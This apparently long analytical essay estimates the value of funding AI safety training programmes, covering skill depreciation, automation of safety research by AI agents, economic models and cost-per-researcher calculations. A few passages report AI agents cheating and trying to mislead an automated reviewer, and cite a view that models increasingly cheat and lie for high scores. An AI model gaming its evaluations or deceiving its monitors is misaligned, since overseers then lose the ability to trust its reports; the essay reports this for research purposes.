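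Concern about AI risk can lead people to build more powerful AI. Anthropic, for example, was founded partly to make AI safer but became another company competing to build frontier models. Labenz recalled that even people who were very worried about AI saw safety researchers' need to study such models as a legitimate argument for founding the company. These models are expensive to train, however, and Labenz's impression was that Anthropic had at first hoped to be less commercial but found that it couldn't compete without bringing in money.

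Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. He sees value in having a group that has long worried publicly about AI for altruistic reasons, and that others turn to when they want to know what to do. This might outweigh the effect of the three companies. He still found it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building had done net harm. He expects some kinds to be extremely bad and others extremely good, depending largely on whether they put people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or helping others understand it.

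Bergal was less worried. She doubts that the companies sped up AI enough for society to have made much use of the lost time. She thinks that without the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. Kidd similarly thinks that if ChatGPT had arrived a year or two later, the safety field would have been too small to do much with the extra time. But his argument covers only safety researchers, and a government might have used two more years well.

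Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Historians could ask the founders and early investors how they became interested in AI, and whether fellowships, conferences or books on existential risk changed their plans. They could also look for other groups that were close to developing RLHF or a product like ChatGPT when OpenAI did. If several were within a few months of it, founding the companies sped up AI progress only slightly.

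Other parts depend on judging what would have happened otherwise. Without OpenAI, Google might have moved more slowly, or a company less interested in safety might have taken OpenAI's place. Even people who agreed that AI would have arrived three years later could disagree about whether three quieter years would have been worth more than three years of public attention.

The history matters less for training grants made in 2026, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons. Bergal expects capacity-building to speed up AI far less in future than it may have done in the past. The remaining worry is the rare trainee who founds an important company. If one trainee in a thousand did so, and the company's harm equalled the good done by a thousand safety researchers, it would cancel the gain from all the other trainees. A survey of 72 alumni would have about a 7% chance of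 including such a founder.

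## Whether the skills will still be useful at the peak

Premise 5 is that the skills trainees learn now will still be useful when the hazard peaks. Skill depreciation, the decline over time in what a person's skills add to safety research, has two main causes. The technology may change, so a method someone learned in 2026 doesn't work on the models of 2033. Or the method may still work, but AI systems can apply it more cheaply than people.

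When the technology changes, researchers can learn the new methods, probably faster than beginners would. Retraining helps less when AI systems take over the researchers' work, because those systems may soon take over the work they retrain for as well.

### Changes in the technology

Some methods have lasted longer than the speed of AI progress would suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) look for ways to train ten common faults out of other models, then classified the methods the agents proposed. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98% of the methods built on an approach from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used a family of training techniques whose most popular version also dates from 2023. A fellow who learned these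 techniques that year would have found them still in use three years later. However, the agents began by reading the published literature, which favours established methods, and three years is short compared with the wait for a peak in 2033 or 2050.

Other skills may not last as long. Many researchers check models by reading their written reasoning, but in October 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours warned that OpenAI's models were becoming unmonitorable. If he is right, specialists in this method may have to learn another. Expertise in a particular benchmark can also go out of date, because a test that separates good models from bad ones today may be too easy for the next generation.

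If changes in technology remove a fraction δ of a skill's value each year, (1 − δ)^t remains after t years. Nobody has measured δ for safety research. People who keep working in the field pick up new methods, so a central guess of 5% a year seems reasonable for them, with a range from zero to 15%. A skill learned in 2026 would then retain 70% of its value in 2033 at the central guess and 32% at the high end. Narrowly specialised training could lose value faster.

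### Newcomers who may never catch up

The most serious objection to training people now is that AI systems will overtake them. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter guessed that "maybe 50%" of the next year's newcomers will never catch up in research ability, and described them as below "intelligence escape velocity". AI systems improve while newcomers practice, so anyone who learns too slowly never gets ahead of the AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already give lower priority to the early stages of recruitment.

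The dates make this plausible. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is close to what a trainee can do after up to a year of preparation for supervised work.

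OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone with research experience who starts training in January 2027 and takes one to two years to become independent would do so between January 2028 and January 2029, around the target date. A student who started an American doctorate that January would still have four or five years to go. A company's target isn't a forecast, though, and OpenAI could miss this one. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend of the announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

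Oliver Habryka replied to the commenter that very little of the field's impact comes from research. He thinks most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the risk. He also sees a role for tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The commenter agreed that the objection is much weaker for policy and communications, but added that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, because nobody gains by working with them. Mentors do teach partly because fellows help with their research, so if an AI system can do a fellow's work, funders will have to find mentors willing to teach for other reasons.

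*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports Habryka's side. The essay argues that new ideas are not the field's greatest need, because AI developers and governments are not applying even basic safety practices that already exist. Its author founded the training programme ML4Good and counts about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni as working in the field, including some at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, but advises readers to discount this figure because of the connection. The essay also credits one person at the campaign group ControlAI with getting Canadian members of parliament from several parties on record and triggering hearings on superintelligence, using a method that others could copy. If campaigners can copy that method, funders may get more from recruiting people to use it than from months of research training.

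Another participant questioned whether the objection holds even for research, because capacity-building attracts very able people who will use AI systems to improve themselves, and nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. The original commenter agreed that five years was unnecessary, but expected that people without some minimum knowledge of AI safety would soon be managing AI agents in jobs that another agent could do. Neither offered evidence. If AI tools do speed up learning, they also make late training more feasible, which weakens the case for starting early.

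The objection is also about everyone who starts, while selective programmes choose from a much smaller group. MATS turns away so many applicants that most of its fellows could belong to the half who keep up. The objection therefore seems stronger against introductory courses than selective fellowships, although many fellows first took a course or joined a university group. 80,000 Hours, at least, doesn't think it is too late to start, and on 30 November 2026 it published an article urging readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety.

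### Automated work on measurable problems

The best evidence that AI can already do some safety research, including some of the work that research fellows do, comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. Chen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a training fellowship.

The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

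share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and a separate system scored it. The agents posted their results on a shared forum so they could build on one another's work. The scoring system disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

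For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. They spent up to eight hours developing each idea, and the experimenters then implemented it. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

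The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each, while a researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. Neither figure includes the cost of the computing power needed to train the models.

But the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed or use the results to improve them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best, so some of their lead will have been luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat there. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison and that researchers at leading companies might have done better.

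A second test is more worrying for people who hope to supply the ideas while AI does the routine work. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own idea in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. Researchers may not have an advantage in originality either. When an AI judge accepted only unusual methods, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In broader tests of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

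The agents still depended on people, who had chosen the faults, validated the benchmarks and written most of the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was tried only once. In a separate test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that model scored 65% on a test covering the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

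Skill at applying known methods to a well-measured problem therefore seems likely to lose much of its value, perhaps before the early peak date of 2027. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents such automation as a way for safety research to keep up as AI begins to build itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models can do this work, though Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks for others to check.

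### Automated work on open questions

AI agents have done worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as Chen's. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

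This method avoids some problems with submitting AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, where reviewers are overworked and their judgements vary a lot. The original authors knew the questions well enough to recognise a superficial answer. But they might have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that much of the work still needs people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", who decide what needs doing and delegate limited pieces of it. OpenAI made these measurements itself, on tasks its staff chose to give to agents, so they could easily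 differ from the share of a randomly chosen researcher's work that an agent could do.

Two essays from November 2026 help explain why agents do so much better on some tasks than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research, conceptual research and direct work to make a particular system safer. He considers designing and running experiments the most obvious fit for current AI. Conceptual research, which includes deciding what an aligned system should be like and how to measure it, depends more on judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate any task measured by a number that is easy to check, even to an AI they don't trust. Humans still have to decide which numbers matter, and some questions are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on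 smarter models.

That boundary will move. frmsaul wants the field to build more benchmarks for safety research so that AI improves at it as quickly as at capabilities research. Each good benchmark lets agents do some work that previously needed human judgement. AI systems may also get better at open questions. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and helped to invent RLHF, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a few months old and could soon be out of date.

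### How AI labour changes the value of human labour

Even if AI systems do most of the research, a trained person may become more productive, because each hour of human judgement can direct more work. A standard formula from economics shows when this happens. Let H be the amount of human labour, A the amount of AI labour and Y the safety research they produce together:

Y = (0.5H^ρ + 0.5A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

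The number ρ describes how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. At lower values each becomes more useful when there is more of the other. The marginal product of human labour, meaning the extra research from a little more of it, is:

0.5 × (Y/H)^(1 − ρ)

With one unit each of human and AI labour, Y is 1 and the marginal product of human labour is 0.5 whatever the value of ρ. If AI labour then rises to 16 units and ρ is 0.5, total output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 4)², or 6.25, and the marginal product of human labour is 0.5 × √6.25, or 1.25. The human researcher has become two and a half times as productive without learning anything new. If ρ is 1, output rises to 8.5 but another unit of human labour still adds 0.5.

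Training people may still be a poor purchase. Suppose a dollar originally bought the same amount of human or AI labour. AI labour then became sixteen times cheaper, so the amount used rose to 16 units. When ρ is 0.5, the marginal product of AI labour has fallen to about 0.31, but a dollar now buys sixteen times as much of it. A dollar spent on computing power for AI researchers therefore adds four times as much research as a dollar spent on people. In general, it adds 16^ρ times as much, so people are the better purchase only if ρ is below zero. Chen and colleagues' hourly rates differ by a factor of almost 40, which would make the gap larger for any ρ above zero.

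Extra research may also be less valuable when researchers have already done a lot. Suppose each doubling of total output, Y, is equally valuable. The value of a little more human labour is then its marginal product divided by Y. With ρ at 0.5, that value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the researcher has become more productive.

| Case | Total output | Marginal product of human labour | Value of that extra output | Research per dollar spent on AI, relative to people |
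|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A = 1, any ρ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A = 16, ρ = 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 16 |
| A = 16, ρ = 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 4 |
| A = 16, ρ close to 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A = 16, ρ = −1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 1/16 |

Nobody appears to have estimated ρ for safety research, and it must differ between tasks. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas added nothing measurable to the agents' work, which suggests that ρ is near 1 for improving scores on known benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did plenty of engineering but made almost no progress, which suggests that AI labour is a poor substitute for what the original authors contributed. ρ may therefore be negative for open questions. The commenter who expects half of newcomers to fall behind is in effect predicting that ρ will be close to 1 for those newcomers' research. If an agent can do everything such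 a person does for $4 an hour, an hour of the person's work saves the field about $4.

A funder might respond by saving money to buy AI labour later. But the formula assumes that anyone can get useful research by spending more on AI. That assumption is reasonable when people can check the work, but much weaker when they can't.

### Skills that may last

The evidence suggests that skill in choosing problems, judging results, and making decisions that other people will trust should keep more of its value than skill in technical execution.

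Kirgis and colleagues provide some experimental support for the idea that choosing problems will remain a useful skill. Chen and colleagues' results narrow that claim, since experienced researchers didn't help when they chose which method to try on a problem that already had benchmarks. The lasting skill is more likely to be noticing a danger that nobody has measured, or seeing that existing measurements measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, because the agents have nothing to improve until someone builds a test. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that they expected people who create research agendas to become more valuable for similar reasons.

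The case that skill at judging results will still be useful is mostly theoretical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and that people find many of them hard to supervise. An automated programme could therefore produce convincing research with errors that both humans and agents miss, leaving developers wrongly confident that their next model is safe. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research. These problems would make good judges of research more valuable, but they also make it less certain that training can produce judges who are good enough.

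AI systems already do part of this checking. Chen and colleagues used automated monitors to find cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that did try might be much harder to catch, and a person who understands the research might notice something the monitor missed.

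Cheating by AI models is also a reason to keep people in charge of important decisions, such as whether a company should release a model. Christiano thinks that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people need to make some changes, such as improving slow-moving institutions, before there is any trustworthy superintelligence to help. A regulator who has spent years earning the trust of colleagues in government would be hard to replace quickly. But these arguments are about who should make the decisions, and a company in a close race might hand them to AI systems anyway. There may also be only a few hundred posts in which one person's judgement matters this much.

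Training programmes may have trouble teaching these skills, because people usually develop research taste by doing projects under supervision. If agents do the routine parts of those projects, newcomers will lose some of the practice through which earlier researchers learned to judge results, but they will be able to attempt more projects. If engineering takes up eight weeks of a ten-week project, a fellow whose agents do the engineering could complete five projects in the same ten weeks and learn from five choices of problem instead of one, provided that a mentor has time to discuss them all.

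Researchers' skills lose more value to changing technology the longer the wait until the hazard peaks, but how much value they lose to AI labour depends on how capable AI is at the peak. The three candidate peak dates are forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive. If the hazard peaks then or later, AI may be most able to replace human researchers when safety work is most valuable, whichever year that is.

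It therefore makes sense to use a single factor, s, for the share of a skill's value at the peak that remains once AI labour is plentiful. In the worked example, s is about 0.1 when ρ is 1, 0.4 when it is 0.5, 1 when it is close to 0 and 1.9 when it is −1. A central guess of 0.5 seems reasonable for fellows who do research. It is also the average if half of them fall behind and contribute nothing, as the commenter's estimate would suggest, and the other half's skills keep their full value.

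With this factor and a 5% yearly loss from changes in technology, skills learned in 2026 would keep about 48% of their value at a peak in 2027, 35% in 2033 and 15% in 2050. For people who go into policy or public communication, s should probably be closer to 1, because much of their value comes from relationships and from being the person others hold responsible.

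## What a training grant returns

To test premise 6, a funder needs to know how much safety work a training grant produces at the hazard peak. Nobody appears to have published this estimate. The closest estimates cover research over whole careers or only the number of new researchers.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a 2023 study for the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares four student programmes and measures their benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time research on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The research must be done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field and at peak productivity.

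Any other year of research counts for more or less than one. CAIS considered research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so a year of it counts as ten. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. For each participant, the modellers multiplied these weights and added up the results over sixty years:

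QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

A programme's benefit is the difference between its participants' QARYs with the programme and without it.

The modellers first considered a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and then has a 2% chance of working as a research scientist for 58 years. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average, and the programme adds 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

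The modellers then added realistic detail in steps for the four actual programmes. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high-school students that included a scholarship. MLSS was CAIS's own summer course for undergraduates, which it had already discontinued. The student group was a composite of several expensive groups at top universities. The stipends paid undergraduates to take up research opportunities in machine learning safety. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each step, alongside their figures for funding a researcher directly.

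| Programme | Cost | Number of participants | Plus career prospects | Plus ability and relevance | Plus productivity, staying in AI and time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | – | – | – | 170 |
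| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | – | – | – | 35 |

Much of the gap between Atlas and the stipends comes from cost per person. The first step implies about 110 Atlas fellows at $80,000 each and about 24 stipends at $2,000 each. The last step cut every result sharply, because most of the research would happen years later and the modellers gave later research less weight. The student group's result fell least, by a factor of about 20, because some members were already doctoral students. Atlas had the youngest participants, and its result fell by a factor of about 70.

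### What readers questioned

The 170 in the table is based on a scientist producing 84 QARYs in a single year. One reader couldn't see how that was possible, and Oliver Zhang of CAIS confirmed that the modellers had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Multiplying the two gives 100, which small deductions for time and productivity reduce to 84.

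This assumption matters for the comparison with training because the modellers compared an exceptional scientist with undergraduates of roughly average ability. A scientist of average ability would score about 17 per $1 million, and the stipends would look twenty times as good instead of twice as good. Some difference is reasonable, since a funder can judge an established scientist's ability more easily than a student's, but the modellers gave no evidence for a factor of ten. Another reader searched the published code for that factor and found every ability setting equal to one. The result depends on the factor, so it must have entered the calculation somewhere, but nobody replied to explain where.

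A third reader asked which of the main inputs came from programme data and which from the opinions of CAIS staff, and whether CAIS still used the results. Nobody answered that either. The modellers had openly described their inputs as "first-pass guesses", and the organisers of Atlas had been too busy to discuss its inputs. In the modellers' tests, sizeable changes to labour costs or job prospects rarely changed a result by more than a factor of three, but switching between two plausible opinions about which topics are relevant could change it by a factor of 1,000.

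The results are now mainly of historical interest, because they are based on programmes and prices from 2023 and on the assumption that people will do research for decades without AI systems taking over much of it. The list of factors is still useful, because anyone estimating the return on training has to either put a number on each factor or deliberately leave it out.

### Research now or research later

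The modellers treated research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. They argued that young research fields often grow exponentially, so early researchers do work that few others are doing and can influence where the field goes. They thought interpretability might have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had begun a year earlier, and considered 30% plausible too. They acknowledged that others would prefer to wait for more advanced models, but expected much current research to carry over, especially work on benchmarks and evaluations.

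Premise 1 implies the opposite preference. If the peak is seven years away and an hour of research at the peak is worth ten times an hour today, in line with Ord's rough figure, the value of research rises by an average of 39% a year until then.

The choice of discount rate changes the modellers' ranking of the four programmes. The student group comes first at a very high rate, because its doctoral students produce research soonest, and ties for last at a very low one. The other three stay in roughly the same order, since they all produce researchers at about the same time.

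The discount rate also affects whether training is better than funding a researcher directly. A rough illustration assumes that all the research from the stipends comes eight years after the grant. At a discount of 20% a year, that research keeps 17% of its value and the stipends score 340, twice as much as the scientist. At 30%, it keeps less than 6%, and the stipends score about 120 and the scientist about 160. With no discount, the stipends score about 2,000 and the scientist about 190. CAIS staff and a funder who accepts premise 1 could therefore disagree about whether to fund the stipends even if they agree about everything that happens to the students.

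### Cost per trainee and per new researcher

Holton and Yagudin estimated AI Safety Camp's cost per person who became a safety researcher because of it. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, or $600 to $3,000 each. If the camp led 5–10% of participants to become safety researchers, the cost per new researcher could be $6,000 to $60,000. Holton and Yagudin gave $12,000–$30,000 as their main range.

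That range is too narrow because it pairs the small budget with the low conversion rate ($12,000) and the large budget with the high one ($30,000). The $300,000 version would cost $30,000 per new researcher at a 10% conversion rate, but $60,000 at 5%.

In the discussion of the assessment, Holton tried converting this into QARYs. Ten years of research for $30,000 gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker pointed out that with CAIS's 20% discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of present research, and that CAIS counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5, counted only half of the recruits, and arrived at about 75. A three-year delay before the recruits began work would halve that figure. However, CAIS multiplied its directly funded scientist's work by ten for relevance, and Holton made no such adjustment for the recruits, so 75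 and 170 aren't comparable.

Fellowships cost much more per person than the camp. In *What would your organisation do with extra funding?* (Howard and Tremlett, 2025), Ryan Kidd said that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. The summer 2026 programme gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power over twelve weeks, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. For autumn 2026, MATS offered a monthly stipend of $5,000 and $8,000 a month for computing power, so the computing budget is now larger than the stipend.

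These sums cover only the main programme, and most fellows go on to an extension of at least six months. Holton and Yagudin estimate that funding an independent safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year, so a six-month extension might add $40,000 and bring the total to about $81,000.

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning engineering for safety work, is cheaper. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA, which taught 27 people in autumn 2025 and 29 in its next course, in early 2026. If the grant paid for only those two courses, the cost was about $18,000 per person. The cost would fall to about $12,000 if the grant also covered a third course of similar size.

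Anthropic's fellowship is probably the most expensive of these. A commercial blog post, Granted AI's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellows 2026 Compute Stipend*, puts the computing budget at about $60,000 per fellow for four months and the total at over $75,000. It also lists a British stipend of £2,310 a week, or about £39,000 over seventeen weeks, so the total with computing included may well be over $100,000.

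A fellowship's cost per additional researcher is even higher. If a fifth of MATS fellows' later safety work is additional, the main MATS programme costs about $204,000 for each fellow's worth of additional work. That is at least three times the highest estimate for AI Safety Camp. But the two programmes serve different purposes, and some people attend both. A camp that interests someone in safety research may achieve little unless a fellowship later trains them, and the fellowship needs applicants.

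### A worked example

Suppose a funder spends $5 million in 2026 on 100 trainees, or $50,000 each. Thirty of them would otherwise never have done safety work. Ten per cent of those thirty leave each year, and the hazard peak lasts three years.

The cost is close to MATS's figure plus a small part of an extension, and the 10% exit rate is a central guess for selective fellowships. The other inputs are invented. The 30% share of trainees who are additional is within the plausible range of 10–40% but above the central guess of 20%.

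After t years, 30 × 0.9^t of the additional trainees remain. If they are useful from year 2 and the peak falls in years 4–6, the grant produces:

30 × (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶) = 30 × 1.78 = 53 peak researcher-years

Dividing $5 million by 53 gives a training cost of about $94,000 each. The table repeats the calculation for other peaks and for slower training that makes people useful only from year 5.

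| Three-year peak | Useful from year 2 | Training cost of each | Useful from year 5 | Training cost of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Years 1–3 (2027–29) | 46 | $108,000 | 0 | – |
| Years 4–6 (2030–32) | 53 | $94,000 | 34 | $149,000 |
| Years 7–9 (2033–35) | 39 | $129,000 | 39 | $129,000 |
| Years 14–16 (2040–42) | 19 | $269,000 | 19 | $269,000 |
| Years 24–26 (2050–52) | 6 | $771,000 | 6 | $771,000 |

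Training pays best when the peak begins as soon as the trainees become useful. For the quicker training, a peak in years 2–4 yields 66 peak researcher-years at $76,000 each. If the peak comes earlier, some of it is over before the trainees are ready, and if it comes later, more of them have left. Very short and very long timelines therefore weaken the case for training.

If the peak comes late, the yield falls gradually, halving about every six and a half years. If it comes early, the loss depends on the type of training. A peak in 2027–29 reduces a fellowship's yield only a little, because its trainees are ready for two of the three years, but it makes a doctorate worthless for this purpose.

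A funder who doesn't know when the peak will start can average the yields across possible dates. If 2027, 2033 and 2050 are equally likely, the quicker training yields an average of 31 peak researcher-years at $164,000 each, compared with 15 at about $331,000 each for the slower training. The slower training would have to produce researchers about twice as valuable to make up for this, even if it cost no more.

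The example assumes that training converts people who would otherwise never have joined the field, but Kidd says much of MATS's effect comes from speeding up researchers who might have joined anyway. Suppose the same grant makes 60 people useful in year 2 instead of year 3. This adds 49 peak researcher-years if the peak falls in years 1–3, slightly more than converting 30 people does, but none if the peak falls in years 4–6.

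### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the case that yields 53 peak researcher-years and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Training cost per peak researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exit | 5% to 15% | $72,000 to $124,000 |
| First useful year | Year 2 to year 5 | $94,000 to $149,000 |
| Cost per trainee | $40,800 to $100,000 | $76,000 to $187,000 |
| Additionality | 40% to 10% | $70,000 to $281,000 |
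| Start of the peak | Year 2 to year 24 | $76,000 to $771,000 |
| Share of skill's value left once AI labour is plentiful | 100% to 10% | $94,000 to $937,000 |

The date of the peak and the effect of AI labour each change the result about tenfold. Better alumni surveys wouldn't reduce either uncertainty, because both depend on how AI develops. Among the inputs programmes could measure, additionality matters most, with a fourfold range. Programmes publish more about retention, but it has a much smaller effect in this case because the peak is only a few years away.

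The length of the peak also matters. A one-year peak in year 4 raises the training cost to $254,000 per peak researcher-year, while a five-year peak beginning the same year lowers it to $62,000. But if the same total risk is spread over more years, each year's work may prevent less of it, so the longer peak doesn't necessarily make training four times as valuable.

The inputs in the example are also more favourable than the central guesses. Suppose additionality is 20%, skills lose 5% of their value a year to changes in technology, AI labour halves the remaining value, and movement into capabilities work cancels an eighth of the gain. The 53 peak researcher-years are then equivalent to about 12 at full value, which cost $413,000 each. A peak in 2027–29 gives almost the same result. A peak in 2033–35 gives about 8, at $662,000 each, and one in 2050–52 gives half a peak researcher-year for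 the whole $5 million.

These adjusted figures are rougher than the example because each is the product of several guesses. If every guess were slightly too pessimistic, the true return could be several times higher. Still, $94,000 looks closer to a good outcome than to a typical one.

### Wages and earlier work

These figures cover only training, not the researchers' wages. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an essay about the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of career transitions and independent research, or about $100,000 per person-year. In the example with a peak in years 4–6, the thirty additional trainees do about 100 person-years of work from year 2 to year 6. At that rate, their wages cost about $10 million, twice as much as the training. With wages included, each peak researcher-year costs about $280,000.

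If a company or government employs the trainee, the original funder gets the later research free, as Holton points out. If the trainee needs another philanthropic grant, that grant competes for funding with the next round of training. Kidd reported in January 2024 that 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for grants to continue as independent researchers, and that 85% of those applicants had succeeded. So just over half of the fellows moved straight from one grant to another.

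Wages could also be much higher than $100,000. In early 2024, Holton and Yagudin listed salaries from $60,000 for a junior independent researcher to $200,000–$300,000 at private organisations, not counting shares. At the upper end, employing a researcher for one peak year costs more than three times as much as the training in the favourable example.

The calculation also leaves out work done before the peak. With a peak in years 4–6, about 46 of the 100 person-years come before it. If each is worth a tenth of a year at the peak, together they add only about 5 peak researcher-years to the 53 worked during the peak. With a peak in 2050–52, the same trainees do about 219 person-years of work before it and 6 during it. At a tenth of the value, the earlier work is worth about 22 peak researcher-years, more than three times as much as the work during the peak. The main reason to train people now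 for a peak in 2050 would therefore be the research they do before it.

Training programs also benefit mentors. Kidd says that several, including Neel Nanda, credit MATS with helping them learn to lead research. This increases the number of people who can supervise others, so counting only the gains to trainees understates the return.

### A few exceptional trainees

The worked example treats the thirty additional trainees as equally productive, which they won't be. The CAIS modellers thought it might be reasonable to rate some researchers several orders of magnitude above others once their publication records are available. They gave students a narrow range of ability because nobody can predict those differences with much confidence beforehand.

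If one of the thirty is 100 times as productive as each of the others, she produces 100 of the group's 129 units of work, or 78%. At an exit rate of 10% a year, she has a 41% chance of leaving the field by year 5. Two identical grants could therefore have very different results because one cohort's exceptional researcher stayed and the other's left. The average cost per peak researcher-year would still be useful to a foundation that funds thousands of trainees, but it would be a poor predictor of what a single cohort will achieve.

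How much work the programme added would also depend mostly on the one researcher who produces 100 of the 129 units. If she would have become a safety researcher anyway, the programme added only 29 units, even though 29 of the 30 people it seemed to convert did change course because of it. This is a serious possibility, because strong applicants usually have other ways into the field. A programme that reports many new researchers may therefore have added less work than one that converted only a few people.

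Differences this large would also make it worth spending much more to keep the best people. If support raised the exceptional trainee's chance of still being in the field in year 5 from 59% to 90%, the expected gain that year would equal the work of about 52 additional ordinary researchers. At the example's rates, adding that many researchers would take about 175 more trainees and cost nearly $9 million. The funder probably couldn't identify the exceptional trainee when she applied, but her mentors and colleagues might be able to after two or three years.

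## Whether to spend early, evenly or late

A training grant can be good value and still be made too early, because money spent on fellowships in 2026 cannot also pay for fellowships in 2030 or for researchers' salaries during the hazard peak. Spending early therefore makes sense only if training now does more good than the same money would do later, after earning interest.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

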